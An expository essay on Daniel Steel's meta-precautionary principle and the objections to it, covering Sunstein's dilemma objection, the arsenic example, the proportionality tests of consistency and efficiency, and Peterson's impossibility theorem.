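# Steel's Meta-Precautionary Principle: Proportionate and Consistent Precaution under Scientific Uncertainty

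## The precautionary principle and the charge that it is trivial or incoherent

The precautionary principle (PP) is a family of principles that favour acting against serious threats before scientists have settled the facts. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues for an interpretation of the PP on which scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious environmental threats, and precautions must be proportionate. Proportionality, in his sense, requires that the rule justifying a precaution not also count against it, and that less costly precautions be preferred among those that pass this test.

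Since the 1980s, governments have written the precautionary principle into more and more environmental agreements, including those on chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and climate change. They did so partly out of regret over earlier decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Precautionary Principles*, regulators had often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

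### Rio, Wingspread and the parts of a precautionary rule

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of two texts that writers on the PP quote more than most. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

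The other dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network published the statement they agreed on in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established some of the cause-and-effect relationships. They added that the proponent of the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

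Under the Rio text, a government may not use lack of certainty as its reason for failing to act, but it may still decline to act for some other reason. The Wingspread text calls for action. Unlike Rio, it does not require that the harm be serious or irreversible, or that the measures be cost-effective. The burden of proof is less drastic than it may sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is usually understood to mean that a company would have to show to some agreed standard, rather than with absolute certainty, that its product is safe.

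Both texts contain a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Steel, following earlier writers, calls these three parts of any precautionary rule the "tripod". Each part can vary, and Neil Manson gives examples in his review of the book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The harm might be catastrophic or irreversible damage. The knowledge condition might be that precedents point to a causal link, or merely that nobody has ruled one out beyond reasonable doubt. The precaution might be a ban, a postponement or more research.

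A "version" of the PP specifies all three parts. Steel gives two examples. In one, the mere possibility that an activity leads to irreversible harm justifies banning it. In the other, some scientific evidence of irreversible harm justifies replacing the activity with a feasible alternative, if one exists. The harm condition is nearly the same in both, but the first version could stop far more activities than the second. Anyone who attacks or defends the precautionary principle therefore has to say which version they mean.

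### The dilemma objection

Critics of the PP have an argument that is meant to work whichever version its defenders choose. Steel calls it the dilemma objection. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The PP has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats. On the strong reading, any scientifically plausible and serious environmental hazard requires precaution.
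2. No reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The weak reading is therefore true but trivial.
3. Environmental regulations carry some risk of harmful effects themselves.
4. The strong reading therefore often forbids the very precautions it requires, which makes it incoherent and so irrational.
5. The PP is therefore either trivial or irrational.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has done the most to advance the charge of incoherence. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) described a continuum of precautionary principles from weak to strong. He called weak versions, such as Rio's, "unobjectionable and important" and directed his criticism at strong ones, such as Wingspread's. He defined a strong PP as one that calls for regulating anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the economic cost.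 To be fair to its defenders, he added a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one person's unsupported alarm would not be enough to require regulation.

Sunstein argued that a principle of this kind gives no guidance at all. In a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, he wrote that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires," because regulation can also cause harm. It can deprive people of benefits, as when slow approval keeps a useful drug from patients. It can replace one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, which may itself affect health.

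Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water involves two of these effects. The American limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration proposed to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses, but in the worst case the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, which is enough to trigger a strong PP. However, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people from local water systems to private wells, which have high levels of contamination. The expense would also lower incomes, and richer people tend to be healthier. Researchers had variously estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs, so a $200 million rule would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein did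 not endorse any of these estimates, and his argument does not require him to, because under a strong PP the plausible possibility of such deaths is already a reason against the stricter limit.

A regulator who compared a worst case of 100 deaths with a worst case of 29 could still reach a decision. The strong PP as Sunstein defined it doesn't allow for that comparison, since any plausible harm triggers it, however small. Steel's wording in step 1 covers only serious hazards. The critic therefore has to show that a regulation's side effects are serious too, which will be true of only some regulations.

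Sunstein also tried to explain why so many people find guidance in a principle that he thinks offers none. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, trust nature more than technology, and judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Most often, Sunstein (2003) wrote, they suffer from "system neglect", which means they look at one problem and miss the wider effects of regulating it. In the arsenic example, they notice the tap water, which is "on screen" in his phrase, but overlook the wells.

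### Sunstein's later view of catastrophe

Sunstein never opposed precautions as such. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He wrote that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, added that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when its costs are immediate and its benefits lie far in the future.

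In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he listed four conditions under which it becomes attractive. One is Knightian uncertainty, named after economist Frank Knight, in which observers can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein's book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) made a similar case for maximin where officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous.

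In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein held that pure uncertainty of this sort does occur in regulation, though it is "pretty rare". He argued that a regulator who faces it should consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the precaution would sacrifice. Suppose that a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and that nobody can say how likely either result is. Maximin favours a ban, but Sunstein thought a regulator might reasonably refuse one because the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. He found strong protective measures reasonable when the danger is a catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible cases. He accepted that this approach might lead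 to too many precautions.

This is a real concession, but it does not undermine Sunstein's 2002 argument, which objected to a principle that any plausible risk could trigger. The rule he later accepted applies only to catastrophes, under unusual ignorance, and after a rough assessment of what would be lost by taking the precaution.

### Why Steel finds the earlier replies insufficient

Defenders of the PP have mostly tried to answer the charge of incoherence and paid less attention to the charge of triviality. Steel reviews their answers and finds each inadequate.

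One common proposal is a *de minimis* condition, which sets a fixed minimum of evidence that a threat must reach before the PP applies. This screens out fanciful dangers on both sides. But the side effects of a precaution can reach the minimum too, and then the PP still recommends both for and against the precaution. Sunstein's strong PP already includes a threshold of plausibility, and the arsenic problem still arises. Sune Holm's *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation* discusses a later defense of the proposal by Wareham and Nardini, who try to use probability to separate negligible risks from the rest. Steel's objection seems to apply to this version too, because it requires only that a precaution's own risks lie above the threshold, wherever the threshold is set and whether it is based on evidence or probability.

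Per Sandin (2006), in *A Paradox Out of Context*, argued that the PP does not contradict itself when it is understood in the context in which people take a precaution. Doctors give antibiotics to surgical patients as a precaution against infection, although widespread use of antibiotics also encourages resistant bacteria. Sandin argued that infection is the danger in question in the operating theatre, and that the prescription is a precaution against that danger only.

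Steel objects that nothing justifies leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision. People who set the rules for prescribing antibiotics clearly should consider resistance. Worse, a defender who ignores a precaution's side effects is doing what Sunstein accused users of the PP of doing. Steel also considers a more charitable reading, on which Sandin is pointing out that a choice about one patient can come out differently from a choice about a general practice. That is true, but it is a difficulty for every decision rule, and it doesn't address the critics' claim that the PP gives contradictory advice within a single framing, for instance when the only question is what the general practice should be. Søren Holm, whose paper with John Harris had provoked Sandin's, similarly maintained in *Reply to Sandin* that the PP still leads to "paradox and paralysis" when one takes full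 account of context.

Other writers appeal to the common view in moral philosophy that a negative duty, to refrain from causing harm, weighs more than a positive duty to do good. If so, the harm a chemical does might count for more than the benefits lost by regulating it, and the arguments for and against regulation would no longer be evenly balanced. Steel answers that this misapplies the distinction. Regulating is an act of a government agency, so if a regulation injures people, the agency has breached a negative duty, whereas the case for regulating rests on the government's positive duty to protect health and the environment. Applied consistently, the distinction favours leaving the chemical unregulated. A defender could reply that the agency is only enforcing the manufacturer's duty not to harm. Even so, the agency would remain responsible for the injuries its regulation caused, and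 the conflict between regulating and not regulating would return.

The most developed of these proposals comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who in 2006 defended maximin for a restricted set of cases. His example, which Sunstein quotes, is a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner took the conditions under which maximin is wise from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or very insecure, the decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

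Steel thinks this rule is coherent only because it is restricted to easy decisions. Critics of the PP already agree that one should take a nearly free precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Their doubts concern hard trade-offs, which the restricted rule doesn't address. The easy case also doesn't show how to decide harder ones, because rules that conflict in harder cases all recommend the precaution in the easy one.

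For example, suppose that a precaution imposes a loss of 1 and is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would impose a loss of 1,000. Maximin favours the precaution because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 1,000. Minimax regret, the rule of minimising the largest amount by which one's choice could fall short of the best available, also favours it, because the precaution risks a regret of 1 and doing nothing risks a regret of 999. If the precaution instead imposes a loss of 600, maximin still favours it, since 600 is less than 1,000. But minimax regret now favours doing nothing, which risks a regret of 400, while the precaution risks a regret of 600 if the catastrophe was never coming. The rules' agreement in the first case therefore doesn't show which one to follow in the second.

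The charge of triviality is less secure, because it depends on how one states Gardiner's conditions. Steel paraphrases one of them as requiring that the precaution have "minimal" costs. Gardiner required only that decision-makers care little for what they give up. He believed that climate change met this condition because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large in absolute terms, were said to be manageable. If he was right, his rule applies to at least one case that people dispute. Sunstein doubts this, arguing that following maximin on climate change would mean far higher energy prices and probably more poverty. Yet he ranks triviality as the weakest of the four objections to maximin that he considers, and he presents his own view as building on the suggestion of Rawls and Gardiner.

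Steel takes up a reply that starts from proportionality, the requirement that a precaution match the size of the threat. Earlier writers had used proportionality to point out that the PP can recommend milder measures than a ban. Steel agrees, but the charge of incoherence doesn't depend on every precaution being a ban. A label, a tax or a stricter limit on arsenic can also have side effects grave enough to trigger the PP, and the usual statements of proportionality are too vague to settle what to do in such cases.

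## The meta-precautionary principle: uncertainty is not a reason for inaction

Steel begins his own answer to the dilemma objection by addressing the charge of triviality. He takes the weak reading of the PP, which critics accept but consider empty, and makes it the most fundamental part of his account, the meta-precautionary principle (MPP). According to Steel, when an environmental threat is serious, "uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction."

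The meta-precautionary principle (MPP) is "meta" because it is a rule about decision rules. A regulator can't use it to choose between limits of 50, 10 and 5 parts per billion for arsenic in drinking water. But Steel holds that the regulator should not make that choice by any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. For example, the MPP excludes a rule of lowering the limit only once scientists agree on how many deaths the present limit of 50 causes. They may disagree about low doses for decades, and the limit would stay at 50 however dangerous it was. The MPP allows both maximin and a rule of adopting the strictest limit that water suppliers can afford, although the two might favour different limits.

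Under the MPP, an official who wants to keep the arsenic limit at 50 may not defend this by pointing out that scientists disagree about low doses, but may argue that the $200 million a year would save more lives if the government spent it on something else. The MPP is therefore weaker than the claim that uncertainty about a serious threat requires a government to act. If that were true, the official would have to do something about the arsenic regardless of what else the money could buy. The MPP is also weaker than the claim that uncertainty requires a ban, which would force the official to close every water supply that contained any arsenic.

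The MPP does more than permit precautions, though it claims so little that it may still look empty. A government violates it if its procedures always lead it to wait for better evidence, even if each postponement looks reasonable. The MPP therefore avoids a complaint by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a government can comply with a weak principle that merely permits precautions and never take one. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, describes the MPP as a condition that any acceptable version of the PP has to meet.

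### What Steel means by scientific uncertainty

Decision theorists usually sort choices by what the chooser knows. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, the chooser knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, the chooser doesn't even know all the outcomes. Many writers apply the PP only under Knightian uncertainty, which Sunstein considers rare in regulation.

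Steel rejects that restriction. He defines scientific uncertainty as scientists' lack of a model whose predictions for the task at hand are empirically well confirmed (quoted in Boyer, 2019, *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*). Uncertainty in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the task. For example, a toxicologist's model might predict well how a large dose affects rats but have little support for predicting how a small dose affects people over four decades.

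The two ways of classifying decisions can give different results. A casino owner can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but has a well-tested model of the odds and so faces no scientific uncertainty about the year's takings. An economist's model of climate damage may assign a probability to every outcome, so the choice looks like a decision under risk. But if nobody has been able to test the model against data from that much warming, Steel would still call the situation scientifically uncertain. The MPP therefore applies to many ordinary regulatory decisions, including some in which officials have numerical estimates.

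Someone willing to use subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is rather than how often something happens, can put a probability on almost anything, so hardly any decision is uncertain in the decision theorist's sense. Steel's definition avoids this result because a person's confidence is not a confirmed model. But a defender of subjective probability can grant that the model is unconfirmed and ask why that matters, since an official's considered judgment still supplies the probabilities needed to compare the expected results of two policies. Steel's definition identifies the cases in which such judgments have poor empirical support, but a further argument is needed to show that officials shouldn't rely on them.

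### Cost-benefit analysis and the charge of triviality

The charge of triviality assumes that everyone already follows the weak reading. Regulators who disregarded asbestos for lack of proof did not follow it, and Birch (2017) describes a more recent case in *Refining the precautionary framework*. In 2005 an expert panel advising the European Union recommended extending animal welfare law to decapods, the order of crustaceans that includes crabs and lobsters. The panel relied on experiments in which opiates seemed to relieve pain in crabs, but a laboratory later failed to reproduce the effect. That laboratory then found better evidence that decapods feel pain, but as of 2017 neither the EU nor Britain had responded. Birch complains that the evidence on such questions is always tentative, and that this has served as a reason to put the issue off. Legislators may also have considered the costs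 to researchers and food producers, so uncertainty may not fully explain the delay.

Steel's main reply is that the MPP conflicts with cost-benefit analysis, a standard method of choosing policies by comparing their expected costs and benefits on one scale, usually money. As Steel describes it, the method supports a precaution only if someone can show that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs. Where no well-confirmed model predicts those costs and benefits, nobody can show this, so the government does nothing because it is uncertain. The MPP therefore rules out relying solely on cost-benefit analysis in such cases, though officials may still use it where prediction is good or as one consideration among several. This restriction matters in practice because governments have required the method. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which made cost-benefit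 analysis a condition for approving new federal regulations. Munthe, who criticises much else in the book, agrees that this conflict with existing practice is enough to make the MPP non-trivial.

The social cost of carbon is a good test of the reply. It is an estimate, in money, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, economists need to know how much the climate will warm, what the warming will do to economies that have never experienced it, and how much weight to give to losses in the distant future. Suppose one model puts the harm at $10 a tonne and another at $200, neither is well confirmed, and a proposed regulation would cut emissions at a cost of $80 a tonne. Nobody can show that the benefits exceed the costs, so an official who requires this to be shown will reject the regulation or wait for a better model.

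A defender of cost-benefit analysis can answer that a sensible analyst would go on to calculate the expected harm. If the two models are equally likely to be right, the expected harm is $105 a tonne and the regulation is worthwhile. The philosopher Greg Bognar defends a general rule of this kind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Under this rule, an analyst treats outcomes as equally probable when there isn't enough information to do better, and then maximises expected value. Bognar thinks the rule leads to the same choices as Gardiner's restricted maximin wherever the latter applies, and that it also covers other cases.

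The weakness of this answer is that equal probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. If the low-damage model comes in two variants, both giving $10, then equal odds for all three models yield an expected harm of about $73, and the same regulation is no longer worthwhile, even though the science has not changed. The encyclopedia applies Sven Ove Hansson's term "tuxedo fallacy" to such reasoning, in which people treat a poorly understood situation as though they knew the odds, as they would in a casino. It also reports a worry that analysts tend to drop unlikely catastrophes from their climate scenarios. A 1 per cent chance that the true figure was $5,000 would add about $50 to the estimate, so the decision could depend on whether analysts included that possibility.

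However, the defender doesn't have to assume equal odds. An analyst could report that the regulation pays for itself if the high-damage model has at least a 37 per cent chance of being right, and leave officials to judge whether it does. Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, uses rough probabilities in a similar way to defend precautions for animals. Failing to protect a sentient animal could do far more harm than needlessly protecting one that isn't sentient, so even a low probability of sentience justifies protection. If failing to protect is 99 times as bad as protecting needlessly, the threshold is a 1 per cent chance of sentience.

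An official who reasons like this isn't paralysed by uncertainty, and so doesn't violate the MPP. Steel's reply to the triviality charge succeeds against cost-benefit analysis as he describes it, which requires somebody to show a net benefit. Against the more flexible kind, he must also claim that people will argue about the rough numbers indefinitely. Birch makes that claim in response to Ng. He argues that nobody knows how to compare a crab's suffering with a rise in food prices, and that a principle that triggers action at a set level of evidence avoids a dispute that could otherwise delay a policy forever. This seems right about crabs, but less obviously right about arsenic, where both sides of the comparison include human deaths.

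### The historical argument for precaution

Even if the MPP does exclude something, Steel still has to explain why governments should adopt it. According to Boyer, he argues from history that there have been many long and costly delays in responding to serious environmental problems, whereas governments have seldom rushed into regulations that were both unnecessary and seriously harmful. Steel presents the MPP as a corrective, on the further premise, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people should look for one when they have systematically made serious errors of one type.

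For examples of delay, Steel can draw on cases like those in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency report. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences described in the report include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, and the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland. Steel then examines the cases that critics have cited as excessive precaution. He finds that in many of them, no government had regulated anything. Where one had, the measure was usually narrow, did little harm and was fairly easy to reverse. One supposed excess was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Steel therefore counts a precaution as excessive only if the danger turned out to be unreal and the precaution itself did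 serious damage.

Steel also explains the imbalance. In the typical case, he writes, an influential party stands to gain in the short term, and the possible harm is uncertain or far away in space or time. The people who would benefit from delay therefore tend to have more information and political power than the people who would suffer from it. This explanation strengthens the argument because it gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Sunstein similarly remarks that politicians may postpone precautions whose benefits lie far in the future.

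The sample is weaker than the explanation because the European Environment Agency compiled its cases to learn from neglected warnings, so their number is little evidence of how often governments err on the side of delay. The agency did look for false positives, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary, but according to edie it found none strong enough to include. In a second report, the agency acknowledged this gap in the first and set out to fill it.

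Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more systematically. They reviewed the literature for alleged false positives, interviewed experts on regulation, and collected 88 cases, of which they judged only four to be genuine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that they had used questionable criteria to classify many highly uncertain risks as real. Because the 88 were cases that somebody had complained about, the result, even if their classification is correct, is evidence that most of the complaints were mistaken, rather than a measure of how often precautions prove unnecessary. It would also be hard for any such search to count the products that regulation stopped people from developing.

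The record also omits warnings that officials ignored and that came to nothing, because a list of regretted delays includes only the ignored warnings that turned out to be true. Suppose that ten out of every hundred ignored warnings were true. A government that had heeded all of them would have prevented ten disasters and taken ninety unnecessary precautions. That might be well worth it if the ninety resembled the saccharin label, but not if they resembled the loss of a useful drug. Steel's finding that past excesses mostly did little harm and could be reversed is therefore more important to his argument than the finding that they were rare. But the few precautions that governments did take are uncertain evidence of how much harm the many others would have done.

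Munthe makes the related criticism that nobody knows whether applying the MPP would have improved matters, so the historical argument seems to presuppose its conclusion. Munthe adds that Steel, who wants to avoid controversial ethical theory, never establishes that the past delays were errors that call for correction. This second point looks less serious, because it takes very little ethical theory to regard avoidable deaths from asbestos as a reason to change how governments decide. Theory becomes necessary in closer cases, where somebody has to say how many benefits are worth giving up to prevent such deaths.

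Boyer asks how far the induction extends. The historical cases concern public policy on health or environmental catastrophes, where scientists had at least a plausible account of how the harm could occur. But Steel does not limit the PP to catastrophes or set a standard of evidence, and he discusses preventive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer thinks some extensions are natural. For example, a driver who knows they usually overestimate their skill has a similar reason to correct for it. However, each new field requires its own evidence of a systematic error.

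### Counting the same harm more than once

Steel wants precaution to influence scientific inference as well as policy. In his view, the amount of evidence needed to accept that a technology is safe depends partly on a value judgment about how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction. Neil Manson objects that this would count a technology's possible harms two or three times, and he doubts that this is fair. In his example, scientists working by precautionary standards are more likely to report that a genetically modified crop may be harmful. A government following the MPP then directs its regulators to use a precautionary rule, and the regulators apply a version of the PP designed for such crops.

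The best reply is that the stages have different functions, and that caution at one stage can be offset at another. The MPP only excludes rules that uncertainty would paralyse, so it adds no weight to any harm. It also doesn't require scientists to exaggerate what they believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of uncertainty factors in toxicology, where regulators take the exposure that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable level for people. The result is a provisional safety margin, not a judgment about how poisonous the substance is. If 50 milligrams is acceptable for animals, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams. A regulator who enforces that limit has counted the uncertainty once, but halving the limit because animal studies are unreliable would count the same uncertainty twice.

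A regulator can also adjust the rule to suit the science. Suppose scientists adopt a sensitive test that wrongly flags one harmless crop in five. A rule that restricts crops after a single positive result will restrict 20 per cent of harmless crops, while one that requires positive results from two independent tests will restrict only 4 per cent. Steel's account allows this adjustment because different versions of the PP can have different knowledge conditions. But a regulator has to make it deliberately, and Manson is right that a regulator who doesn't know how the scientists set their standards could easily count the same harm twice.

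### Whether a rule about rules makes laws too coarse

The philosopher Colin Klein raises a different problem in response to Birch's *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, which proposes a version of the PP for deciding which animals the law should protect. Under Birch's version, if good experiments find at least one credible sign of sentience in one species, animal welfare law should cover the whole order to which that species belongs. Klein finds it plausible to extend the PP to animals but, following Steel, regards the PP as a "meta-norm" and expects laws based on it to be too coarse-grained to be proportionate. A principle that only rules out a kind of reasoning gives legislators little help in matching a particular restriction to a particular danger.

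Part of the reply is that Steel never meant the MPP to match precautions to threats alone, and leaves that to specific versions of the PP and the requirement of proportionality. Birch also defends some coarseness, because when there is evidence about one species and none about its relatives, protecting only that species would leave the others exposed merely because nobody had studied them. Birch's framework determines which animals the law covers and leaves the details to later legislation, which should consist of cost-effective measures.

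Klein had also suggested that precaution could count against protecting decapods, because research on them might help to cure cancer. Birch answers that welfare law could cover decapods without banning this research. It could instead require researchers to limit the animals' suffering. Legislators would decide how finely the law distinguished between laboratories, fishing boats and restaurant kitchens, and they could write crude measures that still complied with the MPP.

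## Proportionality: how consistency and efficiency limit precaution

Steel makes proportionality more precise by dividing it into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that people prefer the less costly of the precautions that can be consistently recommended.

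Efficiency applies only to precautions that a version of the PP already recommends. Otherwise it would favor doing almost nothing, which is usually cheapest. A carbon tax of one cent a tonne costs less than any serious tax, but a version that calls for significant restrictions on emissions doesn't recommend it, so efficiency doesn't favor it. Steel adds that the MPP also applies to comparisons of cost, so officials may not keep postponing a precaution because they are unsure which one is cheapest.

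### Choosing a version of the principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Steel chooses a version of the principle. Officials first set a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They then adopt the knowledge condition that demands the least evidence while still yielding a consistent rule. They start with weak evidence because demanding more delays action, and they ask for more only if the rule would otherwise rule out its own precautions.

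Steel's main example is climate change, where the target is to avoid a catastrophe. He thinks the word "catastrophe" is reasonable because "many millions of people could suffer severely harmful outcomes," as Neil Manson quotes him in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The weakest knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Burning fossil fuels meets that condition, but so does taxing them, since a tax could conceivably cause a depression that leads to war. A rule with this condition would recommend both for and against the tax, so it fails the consistency requirement.

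The next condition up is that scientists know of a plausible mechanism by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. Emitting greenhouse gases meets this condition, because the gases trap heat and enough warming could flood coasts and ruin harvests. Steel denies that a carbon tax meets it. He cites an estimate that an effective tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, and he finds little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe. Spread over the 35 years from the book's publication to 2050, even the higher figure would reduce annual growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Under this condition, the rule supports restricting emissions and gives no reason to reject the tax, so officials can stop at this condition. Boyer quotes Steel's preferred version, under which an activity with a plausible mechanism for catastrophe "should be phased out or significantly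 restricted".

The same rule excludes some harsher measures. If governments banned all fossil fuels tomorrow, tractors and cargo ships would stop, and there is a plausible mechanism by which this would cause famine. The ban therefore fails the consistency test. If a carbon tax and a set of detailed regulations would both meet the target, but the regulations would cost twice as much, the tax is preferable on grounds of efficiency.

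Steel uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate a precaution that could fail the consistency test. He writes that if no version of the PP can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances, then the PP cannot justify it. He states this only as a conditional, but the test might go as follows. Supporters of the invasion argued that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction and might use them or give them to terrorists. If the harm to be avoided is the violent death of many thousands of people, then any knowledge condition weak enough to admit the evidence about the weapons would also admit the stronger evidence that an invasion would kill thousands. A stricter condition wouldn't help, because it would rule out the case for the war before it ruled out the case against it.

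### How this answers Sunstein

Sunstein is right that versions of the PP are incoherent if any plausible harm can trigger them. But Steel's account allows different harm and knowledge conditions, so a contradiction in one version is a reason to try another. To show that the PP as a whole is incoherent, Sunstein would have to show that precautions generally have side effects as grave, and as well supported by evidence, as the threats they address. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply by the economist Alan Randall, who says the charge of paralysis assumes that every risk triggers the PP and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically equal.

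Sunstein's arsenic figures show how the answer works. Suppose officials aim to avoid any policy that might plausibly cause more than 60 deaths a year (an invented target). The old limit might cause more than 100, while the highest estimate for the stricter limit was about 29. The rule therefore recommends the stricter limit without also ruling it out. If the target were 20 deaths, both limits could exceed it, and officials would have to ask whether a stricter knowledge condition excluded one danger and not the other. If none did, the PP would recommend neither policy. That is a limitation, but it is less damaging than a contradiction because officials can decide by some other rule.

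The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the target. Munthe objects that consistency and efficiency test precautions, not versions of the PP. A great many versions can recommend precautions that pass both tests, and they differ widely in how much they would have people give up for safety. Steel's procedure narrows the choice by selecting a knowledge condition once officials have a target, and Boyer notes that an appendix to the book contains a uniqueness theorem about suitable versions. But the procedure doesn't select the target. A supporter of the Iraq war could define the harm as a nuclear attack on an American city, which the invasion would not cause, and so obtain a consistent rule that ignored every Iraqi death. Steel criticised Sandin for leaving plausible and significant harms out of a decision in this way. To exclude such a target, Steel needs an ethical claim about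 whose deaths count, and Munthe is right that consistency cannot supply one.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson objects that Steel doesn't define "catastrophe". He argues that the concept remains unclear even though most people will agree that mass suffering from climate change is catastrophic and that slightly slower growth is not. He adds that nobody has explained how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He makes the same objection about "irreversible" damage, which Steel seems to understand as damage from which recovery takes a long time, without saying how long.

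Even a carbon tax may not be consistent with the rule, because that depends on who bears the loss in world output as well as on its size. The 3.5 per cent loss is an average, and a badly designed tax could put much of the burden on people who can barely afford food and fuel. Many millions of them might then suffer severe harm, which was Steel's reason for calling climate change catastrophic. His best reply would be to apply that criterion to both policies and ignore the labels "health" and "economic". If a government returned the revenue to poor households, the tax would probably be consistent with the rule.

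### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson brought a different charge against the PP. He argued that it conflicts with other principles of rational choice, whether or not it contradicts itself. His argument concerns decision-makers who can say which outcomes are better and which are more likely but who have no numerical probabilities. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the PP. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of Peterson's stronger theorem:

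1. Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other act, provided that neither outcome is negligibly unlikely.
2. The Archimedean condition: if a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
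3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. Total order: preferences cover every pair of acts and are consistent, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Peterson proved that these premises cannot all be true, and concluded that people should give up the precaution premise. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how they conflict. Policy A carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, B carries 1.5 per cent and C carries 2 per cent. Suppose a difference of one percentage point is enough to trigger the precaution premise but half a point is not, and that B and C bring just enough ordinary benefit to make B exactly as good as A and C exactly as good as B. Then C should be exactly as good as A. But C's risk is one point higher, so A is preferable under the precaution premise.

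Steel accepts the precaution premise and rejects the Archimedean condition. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) quotes his argument, which concerns officials who can only classify outcomes as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for them as strong, some, minimal or merely possible. Steel thinks these officials could not say, except arbitrarily, how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become to exactly offset a better chance of an excellent outcome. Boyer-Kassem suggests Peterson could reply that the theorem requires only that a finer scale could exist in principle, so it doesn't matter that these officials lack one.

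Boyer-Kassem, the Boyer who reviewed Steel's book, makes three objections of his own. Peterson assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but many writers think the PP matters most when people can't, as when nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. The Archimedean condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for fatal risks, which contradicts the PP. And the precaution premise depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

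To illustrate this last objection, Boyer-Kassem describes a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the first method would kill the repair team in one scenario with a 10 per cent chance, and the second would kill them in five scenarios with a 4 per cent chance each. The second method is twice as likely to kill the team, but Peterson's premise favours it because each of its fatal scenarios is less likely than the first method's.

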